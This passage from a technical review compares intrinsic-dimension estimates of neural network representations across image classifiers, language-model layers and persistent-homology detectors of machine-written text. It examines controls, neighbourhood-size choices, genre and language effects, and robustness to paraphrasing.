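Pooled estimates can therefore agree between two collections whose classes are very different, or disagree because one collection contains more pictures from its simpler classes. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope et al., 2021) ranks seven image collections by dimension and gets the same ranking with three neighbourhood sizes. That stability is useful, but it can't show how much of a collection's rank comes from its mix of classes.

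Ansuini and colleagues plotted a separate profile for each of seven image categories, and the curves were broadly similar in AlexNet. But five of the categories were dog breeds, including the Shih Tzu and the Yorkshire terrier, so this is a weak test of whether the profile varies with the subject of the images.

### Other explanations for agreement between networks

Sample size can't explain differences between classes within CIFAR-10 or within CIFAR-100, because each collection has the same number of pictures in every class. It could explain part of any agreement between networks on the level of their estimates, since the same shortfall would affect every network. Comparing the two collections would need care, because CIFAR-10 has ten times as many pictures per class.

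Shared training images are a larger concern for Ansuini and colleagues' study, because its 14 pretrained networks were all trained on ImageNet. Scheidt and Hansen report agreement across pretraining strategies, which is evidence against this explanation, although different strategies can still use the same images. Ansuini and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks, and Scheidt and Hansen tested only transformers.

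*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) tests two types of network on each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. It uses a different method, compressing the activations to find the fewest coordinates that preserve the classifier's performance. Eight coordinates, or even four, were enough. CIFAR-10 seemed to need more than MNIST, but better networks needed fewer, so the number also depended on the network.

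*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) makes a wider comparison in chemistry, testing models with different architectures and training data on four collections of molecules and materials. The estimated dimension was about 5 for one collection, 8 for another and 10 for the other two, and the models' estimates for each collection fell within a fairly narrow range. Shared training data or a shared design is therefore a less convincing explanation of the general pattern. However, models without built-in rules for handling rotation had consistently higher estimates, so architecture did affect the size of the estimates.

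The hardest alternative to exclude is that the networks merely pass on differences already present in the pixels. Brown and colleagues found large differences between classes without using a classifier, and an untrained VGG-16 roughly preserves the dimension of its input, so several untrained networks might rank the classes in the same order. Although this wouldn't matter to someone measuring the complexity of the pictures, it would be a problem for Scheidt and Hansen's conclusion that different models learn similar representations. That conclusion requires trained networks to agree more closely than the pixels alone would explain.

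The same error could also affect a class's estimate in every network. Suppose one picture in every hundred has a near-copy in the same class, 20 times closer than its next neighbour. The maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN would then give about 12.6 for a class whose estimate would otherwise be 20. Near-copies are likely to stay close together in any network, so the estimate would be misleadingly low by the same amount in all of them. Leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues did, would largely prevent this error.

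*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) studies which individual features 162 vision models share rather than their intrinsic dimension, but its controls would help here. The ranking of models by how widely shared their features were largely held when the image set changed (rank correlation 0.81) and when whole families of models were left out (0.83). Raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the minimum, so training must account for most of the sharing. Applying the same controls to the dimension of each class would separate the effect of training from the effects of the images and the architecture.

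The recent paper *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* reports that models with lower local dimension (measured around individual points) tend to have representations more like those of other models. If so, a comparison limited to a few strong networks may find closer agreement than one that also includes weaker networks.

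## Language models: the middle-layer peak across five models and three corpora

The image studies mostly kept the pictures fixed and changed the network. Cheng and colleagues changed both the network and the data, measuring five language models on three corpora. In all 15 combinations, the estimated dimension rose to a peak partway through the network and then fell. They argue that the peak marks the layers where a model first extracts the grammar and meaning of a text. Their claim concerns how the estimates change across layers rather than how large they are.

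### What agreed and what didn't

The models were OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. The number in each name is roughly the model's parameter count in billions. The corpora were BookCorpus (novels in lower case), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and a sample of 10,000 documents from the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text). Each model processed five sets of 10,000 sequences from each corpus, which gave 75 clouds of last-token vectors to measure at every layer. The sequences could stop anywhere in a sentence, so the last token might be a noun, a comma or "the".

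To compare peaks, Cheng and colleagues defined the end of a peak as the first inflection point after the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, where the fall begins to level off. They defined the beginning as the point on the way up where the dimension is about the same as at the end. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Each model's peak began at nearly the same layer on all three corpora.

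The profile varied little across corpora but more across models. Every model had a peak, but OPT's began about where the others' ended. Every model also had a second rise near the output, usually smaller than the first. In OLMo the two were equally high, so the layer with the highest estimate would not reliably show where its main peak is. OLMo's tokeniser is a modified version of Pythia's, so the tokeniser is unlikely to explain the difference between those two models.

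OPT's late peak seems to occur across the OPT family. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) measured intrinsic dimension in three OPT and three Pythia models. The OPT estimates peaked at layers 9 of 12, 15 of 24 and 25 of 40 (63% to 75% of the way through), and the Pythia estimates at layers 3 of 12, 12 of 24 and 13 of 32 (25% to 50%). Of the five models in the earlier study, OPT is the only one that uses absolute position encodings and the only one that uses the ReLU activation function. Either might delay the peak, but OPT's training data and tokeniser also differ from the others'.

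Every model had lower estimates on BookCorpus than on the Pile or WikiText. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because BookCorpus, which consists of lower-case novels, is the least like the models' training data. That can be only part of the explanation, because OPT's training data included BookCorpus and its estimates were lower there too.

A narrower vocabulary is another possible cause. In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) measured intrinsic dimension in OPT models on datasets including tweets, French Wikipedia and Java code. In OPT-6.7B, datasets with larger vocabularies tended to have higher dimensions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The correlation with vocabulary entropy, which is higher when a text uses many words about equally often, was 0.44. Novels in lower case might have both a small vocabulary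 and low vocabulary entropy. Repeating the measurements on sequences sampled so that all three corpora had equally varied vocabularies would test this.

### How similar the five models are

All five models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Each has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 coordinates and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. The developers of Llama and Mistral haven't disclosed their training data, but Cheng and colleagues think it probably resembles the mixture of web pages, code, books and papers used to train the other three. The agreement is therefore good evidence about mid-sized models of this standard design, but much weaker evidence about models that process text in both directions or were trained on very different text.

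Each model also comes from a single training run. The study's error bars come from dividing the text into five sets, so they measure how much an estimate varies between text samples, but not between training runs. Training the same model several times from different random starting weights would separate the two sources of variation. It might show, for instance, whether OLMo's second peak comes from its design or is peculiar to one run.

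### Whether the models agree on which texts are similar

Two clouds can have the same dimension and still arrange their texts in unrelated ways. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared which texts were neighbours, using a measure called information imbalance. Take each text's nearest neighbour in layer A of one model, and find how that neighbour ranks by distance from the same text in layer B of another model. With N texts, the information imbalance is

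Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of each text's nearest neighbour in A)

The value is close to 0 if neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and about 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Cheng and colleagues looked for pairs of layers with a value below 0.1. With 10,000 texts, a value below 0.1 means an average rank below 500, compared with about 5,000 by chance.

They found many such pairs wherever they compared the peak layers of one model with those of another. This was true even of OPT, so the layers in its late peak arrange texts much as the earlier layers of other models do. This is better evidence of a shared stage of processing than the shape of the curves alone, because it doesn't depend on the dimension estimate or the choice of k. But some values outside the peaks were also low, so two models can agree without a high dimension. Of the three other similarity measures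 Cheng and colleagues tried, only one gave interpretable results, which broadly agreed with these.

Most nearest neighbours in the peak layers probably had something in common other than their last word. Cheng and colleagues found that these neighbours were far apart in the first layer, where a last-token vector reflects little besides the last token itself. The objection that texts ending in the same word will be neighbours in any model is therefore weaker at the peak than in other layers.

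### Longer sequences, other model sizes and earlier checkpoints

The peak might have been specific to texts as short as twenty words, but Cheng and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the measurements with 128-token sequences for Pythia and OPT on the Pile. These two models are a sensible choice because one peaks early and the other late. The check doesn't cover the other three models or the other corpora, and 128 tokens is still only about a paragraph.

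The profile had the same shape in a smaller Pythia model (2.8 billion parameters, vectors of 2,560 coordinates) and a larger one (12 billion parameters, vectors of 5,120 coordinates), but the peak was higher in larger models. It rose much more between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters than between 6.9 and 12 billion. The height of the peak didn't grow in proportion to the number of coordinates.

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni had reported something similar for three OPT models with vectors of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 coordinates. The highest estimate at any layer was below 100 for all but a few datasets, and its range across datasets was much the same in each model. Larger models had slightly higher estimates. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes may each recover the dimension of the data itself. But an estimator that underestimates more as the true dimension rises would also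 shrink the differences between models, so similar ranges don't show that the true dimensions are equally similar.

Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Cheng and colleagues measured several, from step 512 to the final step, 143,000. The estimates began low at every layer, then grew and became more peaked. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello followed eight checkpoints of the same model and found that the layer with the highest estimate changed during training before settling at layer 13. The arrangement of a transformer's layers is therefore not enough to produce the peak. This evidence comes from a single training run, though it fits the flat profile of the untrained image classifier in the previous section.

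In the remaining control, which used shuffled text, the estimates stayed low through all the layers of every model. This result is important because the estimates changed when they should have. The shuffled sequences had roughly the same mix of final words as the originals, so a change in that mix can't explain the drop. But the control can't show whether the peak depends on grammar, meaning or the text being predictable.

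### Choosing the neighbourhood size by eye

For each model and corpus, Cheng and colleagues chose one neighbourhood size k for all the layers, with separate choices for real and shuffled text:

| Model | BookCorpus: real, shuffled | The Pile: real, shuffled | WikiText: real, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32, 128 | 64, 128 | 64, 16 |
| Mistral | 64, 128 | 128, 256 | 64, 32 |
| OLMo | 32, 8 | 32, 128 | 32, 16 |
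| OPT | 16, 16 | 32, 16 | 16, 16 |
| Pythia | 32, 32 | 32, 64 | 32, 16 |

They then halved and doubled k for each model. The curves kept their shape and the values changed very little. This supports the peak on real text, but it doesn't fully cover the comparison with shuffled text. The values of k used for real and shuffled text differ by a factor of two in eight of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, and by a factor of four in another four. For Llama on BookCorpus, for example, the check would run from 16 to 64, while the shuffled estimate used 128.

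Even so, the differences in k probably didn't produce the result. Shuffled text had a larger k than real text in six combinations and a smaller k in another six. Its k was usually larger on the Pile and smaller on WikiText. If a larger k tended to lower the estimate, these differences would lower the shuffled estimates on the Pile but raise them on WikiText. The comparison is cleaner on BookCorpus, where OPT and Pythia had the same k for real and shuffled text. Cheng and colleagues report that the peaks on BookCorpus were still significantly higher for real text. Plotting real and shuffled text at every k would have been simpler, since the search for a plateau requires those estimates anyway.

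The same issue affects the checkpoints. On the Pile and WikiText, Cheng and colleagues used k = 4 at step 512 and k = 32 for the finished model. Noise probably raised the estimates from the smaller neighbourhoods, which would make the growth during training look smaller than it was. On BookCorpus they used k = 32 throughout.

A choice made by eye may also be hard to repeat. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello followed the same procedure with the same Pythia model, also using 10,000 sequences of 20 words from the Pile. The two studies chose these values:

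| Pythia-6.9B on the Pile | Earlier study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | 32 | 64 |
| Step 16,000 | 32 | 32 |
| Step 64,000 | 64 | 16 |
| Finished model | 32 | 16 |

The two studies share a first author, but their choices still differ by up to a factor of four. If the plateau is wide, this hardly matters for the profile. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello report that halving or doubling k moved the peak by no more than four layers in any of their nine models. The largest shifts were in Pythia-410M and the speech model Whisper, where the curve was nearly flat near the peak.

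Four layers is a sixth of Pythia-410M's depth, so the estimate is accurate enough to place the peak in the middle of the network but not to match it to a particular layer. This affects the main result of the study, which reports that the layer with the highest dimension was usually within one layer of the one that best predicted brain activity. That closeness may depend partly on the choice of k, at least in models with a flat peak.

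The value of k may also affect what the estimate describes. With 10,000 sequences and a k of 32, Osman and colleagues' threshold is about 156 distinct final words. Ordinary text has far more, so the estimates should largely reflect variation across the vocabulary. But around one English word in 20 is "the", so about 500 sequences would end in it, enough to fill the neighbourhood of any one of them at every k used for real text. The estimate may therefore combine variation between words with variation in how a few very common words are represented in different contexts, and a larger k would shift the balance towards variation between words.

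### How the point cloud can reverse the shuffled control

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured a different kind of cloud, made from a single prompt with one point per token. They used the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 prompts from the Pile. Their main models were Llama, Mistral and Pythia, in the same versions that Cheng and colleagues used. The estimates again peaked in the early to middle layers.

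Shuffling had the opposite effect. Viswanathan and colleagues cut each prompt into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 equal blocks and put the blocks in random order. With 1,024 blocks, every token was shuffled. In Llama, the peak for an example prompt rose as the blocks got smaller, and the average over all 2,244 prompts was also higher after full shuffling. The other two models showed the same pattern in a smaller test, and the Llama result held when GRIDE used neighbours up to the eighth.

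Viswanathan and colleagues then compared the two kinds of cloud directly. They took a 20-token stretch from each of the same 2,244 prompts and built a cloud from the last token of each stretch. Real text then had a higher peak than shuffled text, as Cheng and colleagues had found, whereas shuffled text had the higher peak when the cloud had one point for each token of a single prompt. The model, corpus and estimator were the same, so the reversal must come from how they built the cloud.

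This makes sense if the two clouds describe different things. A cloud of last tokens shows how texts differ from one another. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the last tokens of shuffled texts are less likely to share any meaning, which leaves fewer ways for the texts to vary. A cloud from one prompt shows how tokens vary within a text. For this cloud, Viswanathan and colleagues link the higher dimension of shuffled text to its higher prediction error. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. Nobody could have predicted whether shuffling would raise or lower the estimate without knowing which cloud it came from.

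The choice of point cloud also affects how models compare. Pythia and OPT had the highest estimates of the five models when Cheng and colleagues used last tokens. When Viswanathan and colleagues used the tokens within each prompt, Pythia's average peak was lower than those of Llama and Mistral. They say this difference had little statistical significance, and it shrank when they used more distant neighbours. OPT's peak was late with both kinds of cloud. In the one prompt Viswanathan and colleagues plotted for OPT-6.7B, it was around layer 20.

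At layer 10 of Llama, near the peak, Viswanathan and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions from each token to its two nearest neighbours. The average was closer to 60 degrees in shuffled prompts than in real ones, so the three points came closer to forming an equilateral triangle. GRIDE assumes that neighbours lie evenly around each token, which would give an average of 90 degrees in any dimension. An average nearer 60 is typical of a sparse sample from a high-dimensional cloud, where most points are near the edge. The within-prompt estimates are therefore probably too low, as the benchmark results would suggest for a cloud of only 1,024 points.

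### An earlier study with a different result

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni had already found an exception to the pattern that shuffling lowers the estimate for last tokens and raises it within a prompt. When they permuted the words of WikiText, the estimated dimension for last tokens rose in all three OPT models, with nearly every estimator they tried.

| Study | Points in each cloud | Estimator | Effect of shuffling |
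|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 sequences, 20 words each | GRIDE, k from 8 to 256 | Lower |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Last tokens of 2,244 sequences, 20 tokens each | GRIDE | Lower |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All 1,024 tokens of one prompt | GRIDE, out to the 8th neighbour | Higher |
| Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni | Last tokens of up to 50,000 texts of varying length | ESS with 10 neighbours, and most others | Higher |

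ESS, their main estimator, estimates dimension from how close to perpendicular the directions are from the centre of a small group of neighbouring points to each point in it. It may respond to shuffling differently from GRIDE. They also used smaller neighbourhoods than Cheng and colleagues did, and texts of different lengths.

The two studies also shuffled words differently. Cheng and colleagues mixed the words of a whole corpus, whereas Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni permuted the words within each text, which keeps its topic recognisable. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because Viswanathan and colleagues also permuted words within each sequence for their last-token comparison, and their estimate fell.

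The variety of final words may have contributed. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni used texts as they came, many of which presumably ended in a full stop. Permuting such a text usually puts another word last, so the sample would contain many more distinct final tokens, which could raise the estimate on Osman and colleagues' account. But this can't be the only cause either. The estimate rose even further when Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni replaced every token in WikiText with a different one according to a fixed random code, which keeps the number of distinct final tokens the same.

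The profiles reported by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni challenge the peak more directly. For most datasets, their ESS estimate was fairly flat across the layers of OPT-6.7B, and they noted that the early peak known from image and protein models was missing. The later study found a clear peak in the same model, on corpora that included three of the same sources. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni also found that different estimators gave different profiles for the same vectors on a dataset of tweets. The agreement between the three corpora has therefore been shown with only one estimator, using neighbourhoods chosen to suit it. Applying GRIDE and ESS to the same last-token vectors would show how much of the peak depends on the estimator.

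Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni checked whether they had enough data. On BookCorpus, at the last layer of OPT-6.7B, the estimates rose with sample size and levelled off at around 10,000 texts. They also tried 12 estimators and discarded three. One of these, MiND ML, returned a dimension of 10 at almost every layer on every dataset, which may have been a ceiling in its settings. Another, DANCo, was nearly right on the 70-dimensional cube, but on language data its estimates were close to the number of coordinates, and the researchers couldn't find settings that produced sensible results.

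### Whether meaning appears in the peak or in the valley

Valeriani and colleagues studied mainly image and protein transformers in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). Cheng and colleagues report that the study also included a preliminary analysis of one language model on one dataset, which found an early peak in dimension, then a valley and sometimes a second peak. Cheng and colleagues found much the same profile but interpret it differently. They place information about meaning in the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues concluded that it comes together in the valley, where the dimension is low.

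Cheng and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, which are small networks trained to read a particular fact from a layer's vectors. Three of their probes had to detect sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, sentences with two clauses in the wrong order, and sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb. Their accuracy was generally at or near its highest within the peak. Another probe, trained to report sentence length, began to do much worse at the start of the peak or shortly before it. In OPT, where the peak is late, both changes also came later. This shared delay is useful evidence that the peak is related to processing grammar and meaning, because otherwise there would be no particular reason for them to be delayed together.

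The methods differed in two ways. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence, whereas Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's vector. Averaging probably reduces the influence of the last token and emphasises what the tokens have in common. Valeriani and colleagues tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works only if inputs with similar meanings are close together, whereas a trained probe can find information that has little effect on the distances between inputs.

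Both conclusions could therefore be right. Meaning may become readable in the peak but dominate the distances only in the valley, once the model has discarded other kinds of variation. The probes' accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak, which is consistent with this. Running both kinds of classifier on averaged and last-token vectors from the same model would show whether the disagreement comes from the type of vector or the type of classifier.

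## Detecting machine-written text: one threshold across domains, languages and generators

A detector with a fixed threshold needs estimates to stay at a similar level across the texts it is used on, which a shared rise and fall across layers does not ensure. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) propose such a detector in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*. They report that human text has a dimension of about 9 in several alphabetic languages and about 7 in Chinese, and that machine-written text averages about 1.5 lower in each language. They conclude that the dimension is roughly the same for all human writing in a given language. If so, a single threshold per language should work regardless of the subject or the model that wrote the text.

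### Computing the dimension of one text

The method treats each text as its own point cloud, with one point per token. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of straight links that joins all the points. On a wire, adding points leaves the total length of this tree almost unchanged. On a sheet, four times as many points halve the typical gap between neighbours, so the total length doubles. In d dimensions, the total length L of a tree joining n points grows as

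L ∝ n^(1 − 1/d)

The name "persistent homology dimension" comes from another way of finding the lengths of the tree's links. This method joins every pair of points closer than some distance, then slowly increases that distance. Persistent homology records the distances at which separate groups of points merge, which are the same as the link lengths.

Tulchinskii and colleagues apply this to a text as follows:

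1. Run the text through an encoder, a network that turns each token into a vector. They use RoBERTa for English and its multilingual relative XLM-R for other languages. Discard the artificial tokens that mark the start and end.
2. Choose eight sample sizes, evenly spaced from 40 tokens up to the length of the text.
3. At each size, draw seven random subsets of the tokens, find the minimum spanning tree of each, and keep the median total length.
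4. Plot the logarithm of this length against the logarithm of the sample size, and fit a straight line with slope κ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice more, average the three slopes, and calculate d = 1/(1 − κ).
6. Classify the text as machine-written if d is below the threshold.

The algorithm samples repeatedly because a simpler version gave estimates that varied by up to 35% with the random seed and were occasionally negative. The detector relies on a small difference in slope. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the tree's length by about 1.85 if the dimension is 9 and by about 1.82 if it is 7.5.

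The growth law describes large numbers of independent points, but each of these texts has at most about 500 points, and they are related, so the estimate may be some way from the true dimension. Estimates for Wikipedia articles also vary widely by method, averaging 9.5 with this one, 5.9 with TwoNN and 11.8 with maximum likelihood. Detection can still work without the true value, as long as the estimates for human and machine text differ consistently.

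### Moving the threshold between domains and generators

Human text from three sources had similar average dimensions: 9.5 for Wikipedia articles, 9.2 for stories posted on Reddit and 9.6 for answers on Stack Exchange. The standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.3.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on one source also works on another. Half the texts were written by humans and half by GPT-3.5. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the texts directly. The table gives the percentage of texts each method classified correctly, with RoBERTa's results in brackets.

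| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 84.3 (99.0) | 78.1 (53.5) | 79.5 (69.0) |
| Reddit | 85.5 (38.8) | 77.6 (99.7) | 77.3 (45.7) |
| Stack Exchange | 83.4 (52.5) | 77.8 (47.3) | 80.0 (99.9) |

The dimension detector's accuracy hardly depends on where the threshold is set. The fine-tuned classifier is almost perfect on the source it was trained on but averages 51% on the others, about the same as guessing. One threshold clearly suits all three sources, but two of them consist of answers to questions, because the Reddit texts in this test were answers rather than stories.

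The dimension detector has no such advantage when the generator changes. It was right 76% to 84% of the time on Wikipedia-style text from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5, whichever generator supplied the training examples, while the fine-tuned classifier was right at least 93% of the time.

An accuracy of 80% would be far too low to justify accusing anyone of cheating. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of human texts, the dimension detector caught 25% of GPT-2's texts, 28% of OPT's and 40% of GPT-3.5's. It still caught more than the other general-purpose detectors in the comparison, except on GPT-2's texts, where a detector that used GPT-2 itself to score the text did better.

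The detector also withstood paraphrasing. After DIPPER, a model that rewrites text, reworded and reordered the machine texts, the three detection rates were 28%, 30% and 41%. The maximum-likelihood estimate was less robust, and its detection rate for GPT-3.5 fell from 47% to 33%. Paraphrasing raised the average persistent homology dimension of GPT-3.5's text from 7.30 to 7.51, but Tulchinskii and colleagues think the increase came mostly from texts that would have escaped detection anyway.

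Testing paraphrasing at a fixed threshold was the right choice. Many studies instead report the AUC, which here is the chance that a random human text has a higher dimension than a random machine text. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can hide a shift in the overall level of the estimates. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) finds that paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUC of five out of nine detectors, while all nine detected fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) reports that the F1 score of Binoculars, one of those nine detectors, fell by 0.196, and F1 does depend on a threshold.

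### When genre matters more than authorship

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, measured a much wider range of writing and found that estimates shift clearly between genres, which they describe as contrary to the 2023 result. Four of the eight authors had also worked on the 2023 paper. The team kept 172,750 texts from a public data set after removing those shorter than 150 tokens and those with unstable or extreme estimates.

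Scientific and technical sources averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopaedic sources 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. The sources ranked in nearly the same order with three encoders (RoBERTa, Gemma and Qwen), so the genre effect isn't peculiar to one of them.

The 2023 paper may have missed the shift because it included no scientific writing. That doesn't explain why its Reddit stories scored slightly below Wikipedia, while stories of the same kind scored highest in the later study. The change of encoder probably isn't the reason, because the orderings are similar. Text length is a more plausible reason, because the 2023 stories were short and the later study left out short texts.

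Suppose the estimated intrinsic dimension of human text averages 8 in science, 9 in encyclopaedias and 10.5 in fiction, and that machine text averages 1.5 lower in each. Suppose also that the estimates in every group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2. Someone who calibrates the detector on encyclopaedic text would set the threshold at 8.25, halfway between the human average of 9 and the machine average of 7.5.

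| Genre | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 58% | 93% |
| Encyclopaedic | 27% | 73% |
| Fiction | 3% | 27% |

The detector would flag more than half of the human scientific texts and miss nearly three-quarters of the machine-written stories. Given a human abstract and a machine-written story, it would rate the story as more human about 72% of the time. Its accuracy on an equal mix of the three genres would still be 67%, compared with 73% if each genre had its own threshold, so reporting only the overall accuracy would hide most of the problem with using one threshold across genres.

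The gap of 1.5 may vary by genre. But the genres in this example differ by up to 2.5, so a single threshold would work poorly even if the gap varied somewhat.

### Non-native writers and the range of vocabulary

The 2023 paper contains evidence of the same problem. Tulchinskii and colleagues used introductions to Wikipedia articles to set a threshold at which the detector was as likely to flag human text as to miss machine text. It wrongly flagged 26.8% of the human introductions. With the same threshold, it flagged fewer than 1% of student essays by native English speakers, but 26% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam.

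They present this as a reduction in bias, which is fair, since detectors from OpenAI and GPTZero flagged 58% and 52% of the non-native essays. But if all human English had about the same dimension, one threshold shouldn't produce false-alarm rates from under 1% to 27%.

After GPT-4 had polished the non-native essays, the detector flagged only 7.7% of them. Editing by a machine had made them look more human.

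Vocabulary probably explains much of this. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension rises with the variety of words in a text and falls when neighbouring sentences repeat the same words. The vectors of repeated words tend to be close together, which shortens the tree.

They also measured 189 human-written texts, each in an elementary, an intermediate and an advanced version. The average estimated dimension rose from 9.5 for elementary to 12.5 for advanced. The figure of 12.5 is hard to reconcile with their remark that advanced texts only approach or slightly exceed fiction, since no genre in their main data averaged more than 10.5. The true rise may be smaller, but even half the reported rise would match the gap between human and machine text.

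### Whether languages differ because of the tokeniser or encoder

Tulchinskii and colleagues compared Wikipedia text in ten languages with ChatGPT text. The estimated intrinsic dimension of human text averaged about 9 in most of the European languages, about 10 in Spanish and Italian, and about 7 in Chinese and Japanese. Within each language, human text tended to have a higher estimate than ChatGPT text, with an AUC between 0.71 for Chinese and 0.83 for Spanish. But the English threshold of 8.25 would flag roughly nine in ten human texts in Chinese as machine-written, if the estimates are normally distributed with the reported spread of about 1.

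Hindi texts also have low dimensions, as Chinese and Japanese texts do. Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024) found values of 6 to 7 for Hindi in *Counter Turing Test (CT²)*.

The 2023 comparison used the same encoder and tokeniser for all ten languages, so a change of encoder or tokeniser can't explain the gap. But the tokeniser may split text in some languages into smaller pieces than in others, and the encoder may have learned some languages better than others. Either could change the estimate even if the languages were equally complex.

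An experiment by Pedashenko and colleagues suggests how large such effects could be. In one version of each text, they replaced about a fifth of the letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets. In another, they shuffled the inner letters of each word. In both versions, they changed a repeated word the same way each time. Both changes make a tokeniser split the words differently. The table gives the median dimension.

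| Encoder | Original text | Look-alike letters | Shuffled inner letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 9.11 | 6.54 | 9.14 |
| Gemma | 8.69 | 8.90 | 11.17 |
| Qwen | 8.11 | 8.87 | 10.25 |

Even with the language unchanged, replacing letters with look-alikes lowered RoBERTa's estimate by about 2.6, more than the difference between English and Chinese. It slightly raised the estimates from the other two encoders. This doesn't isolate the tokeniser's effect, because the altered text is also unlike most of an encoder's training data.

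The existing results can't separate the three explanations. A better test would estimate the intrinsic dimension of translations of the same articles, using several encoders with different tokenisers. If the estimates for the Chinese versions were about two lower with every encoder, the difference would probably come from the language.

Even for ordinary English, a new encoder needs a new threshold. *Short-PHD* (Wei, Mao and colleagues, 2025) remeasured the 2023 data with Llama-3-8B. Human Wikipedia text averaged 10.7, compared with 9.5 in the original study, and GPT-3.5's text averaged 8.9. A threshold of 8.25 would classify about two-thirds of the GPT-3.5 texts as human. The encoder's size also matters. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the median for human texts rose from 9.4 with the smallest of six Qwen3 models to 10.4 with the largest.

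### Short texts

Short texts give unstable estimates because the fitted line covers only a narrow range of sample sizes. For a 300-token text, the sizes run from 40 to 300, but for a 50-token text, only from 40 to 50. Suppose the correct estimate is 9, and the tree at the largest size comes out 1% too long. If the slope depended only on the two end points, the longer text would give an estimate of 9.4 and the shorter one about 15.

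The most extreme errors in the 2023 paper fit this explanation. One machine-written text with an estimated dimension of 31 is only two sentences long. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the spread of estimates stabilises only above about 150 tokens.

Length could also produce a misleading difference in dimension if human texts were always longer or shorter than machine texts. In the 2023 data, Wei and colleagues counted an average of 461 tokens for human Wikipedia texts and 165 for GPT-3.5's. The Reddit averages were 153 and 276. Human text had the higher dimension in both cases, so length doesn't explain the direction of the difference, though it may affect its size.

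Wei and colleagues propose Short-PHD, which puts an unrelated passage in front of the text so that the cloud contains more points. They do this with each of 12 passages about how to recognise machine writing and average the estimates. The table gives the mean for each group, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Texts | Original method | Short-PHD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, human | 10.70 (1.01) | 10.81 (0.85) |
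| Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 | 8.93 (1.54) | 9.23 (1.00) |
| Reddit, human | 10.17 (1.49) | 10.26 (0.79) |
| Reddit, GPT-3.5 | 8.84 (0.79) | 9.23 (0.67) |

The gap between human and machine text narrows slightly, but the spread narrows more, so the two overlap less. On other texts cut to 50 tokens, the average AUC for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rose from 0.65 to 0.83.

The drawback of Short-PHD is that its estimate depends on the passage as well as the text. The method assumes the two are unrelated, so an article about detecting machine writing might get an unusual score. A different set of passages might also need a different threshold. Short-PHD makes the estimate less noisy, but nothing in its design removes the effect of genre.

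### Newer generators

In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024), Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues added GPT-4o text to the three sources used in the 2023 transfer test. The dimension detector still transferred well between sources for the older GPT-3.5 text, but they report that it "completely fails" on GPT-4o. In the Hindi study, Kavathekar and colleagues found that text by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard had about the same dimension as human text, while text by the smaller Gemma models was easier to distinguish.

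Wei and colleagues found no such collapse. On 50-token texts, the original method had an AUC of 0.63 and 0.66 for GPT-4o in two domains, compared with 0.66 in both for GPT-3.5. Detection was weak for both models, but GPT-4o was hardly any harder to detect. The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of text, and their measures also differ. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested classifiers on text from generators they hadn't been trained on, so a shift in the estimated dimensions could make the classifiers fail even if human text still tended to score higher than GPT-4o's. Publishing the average dimensions of the human and GPT-4o texts would show whether this happened.

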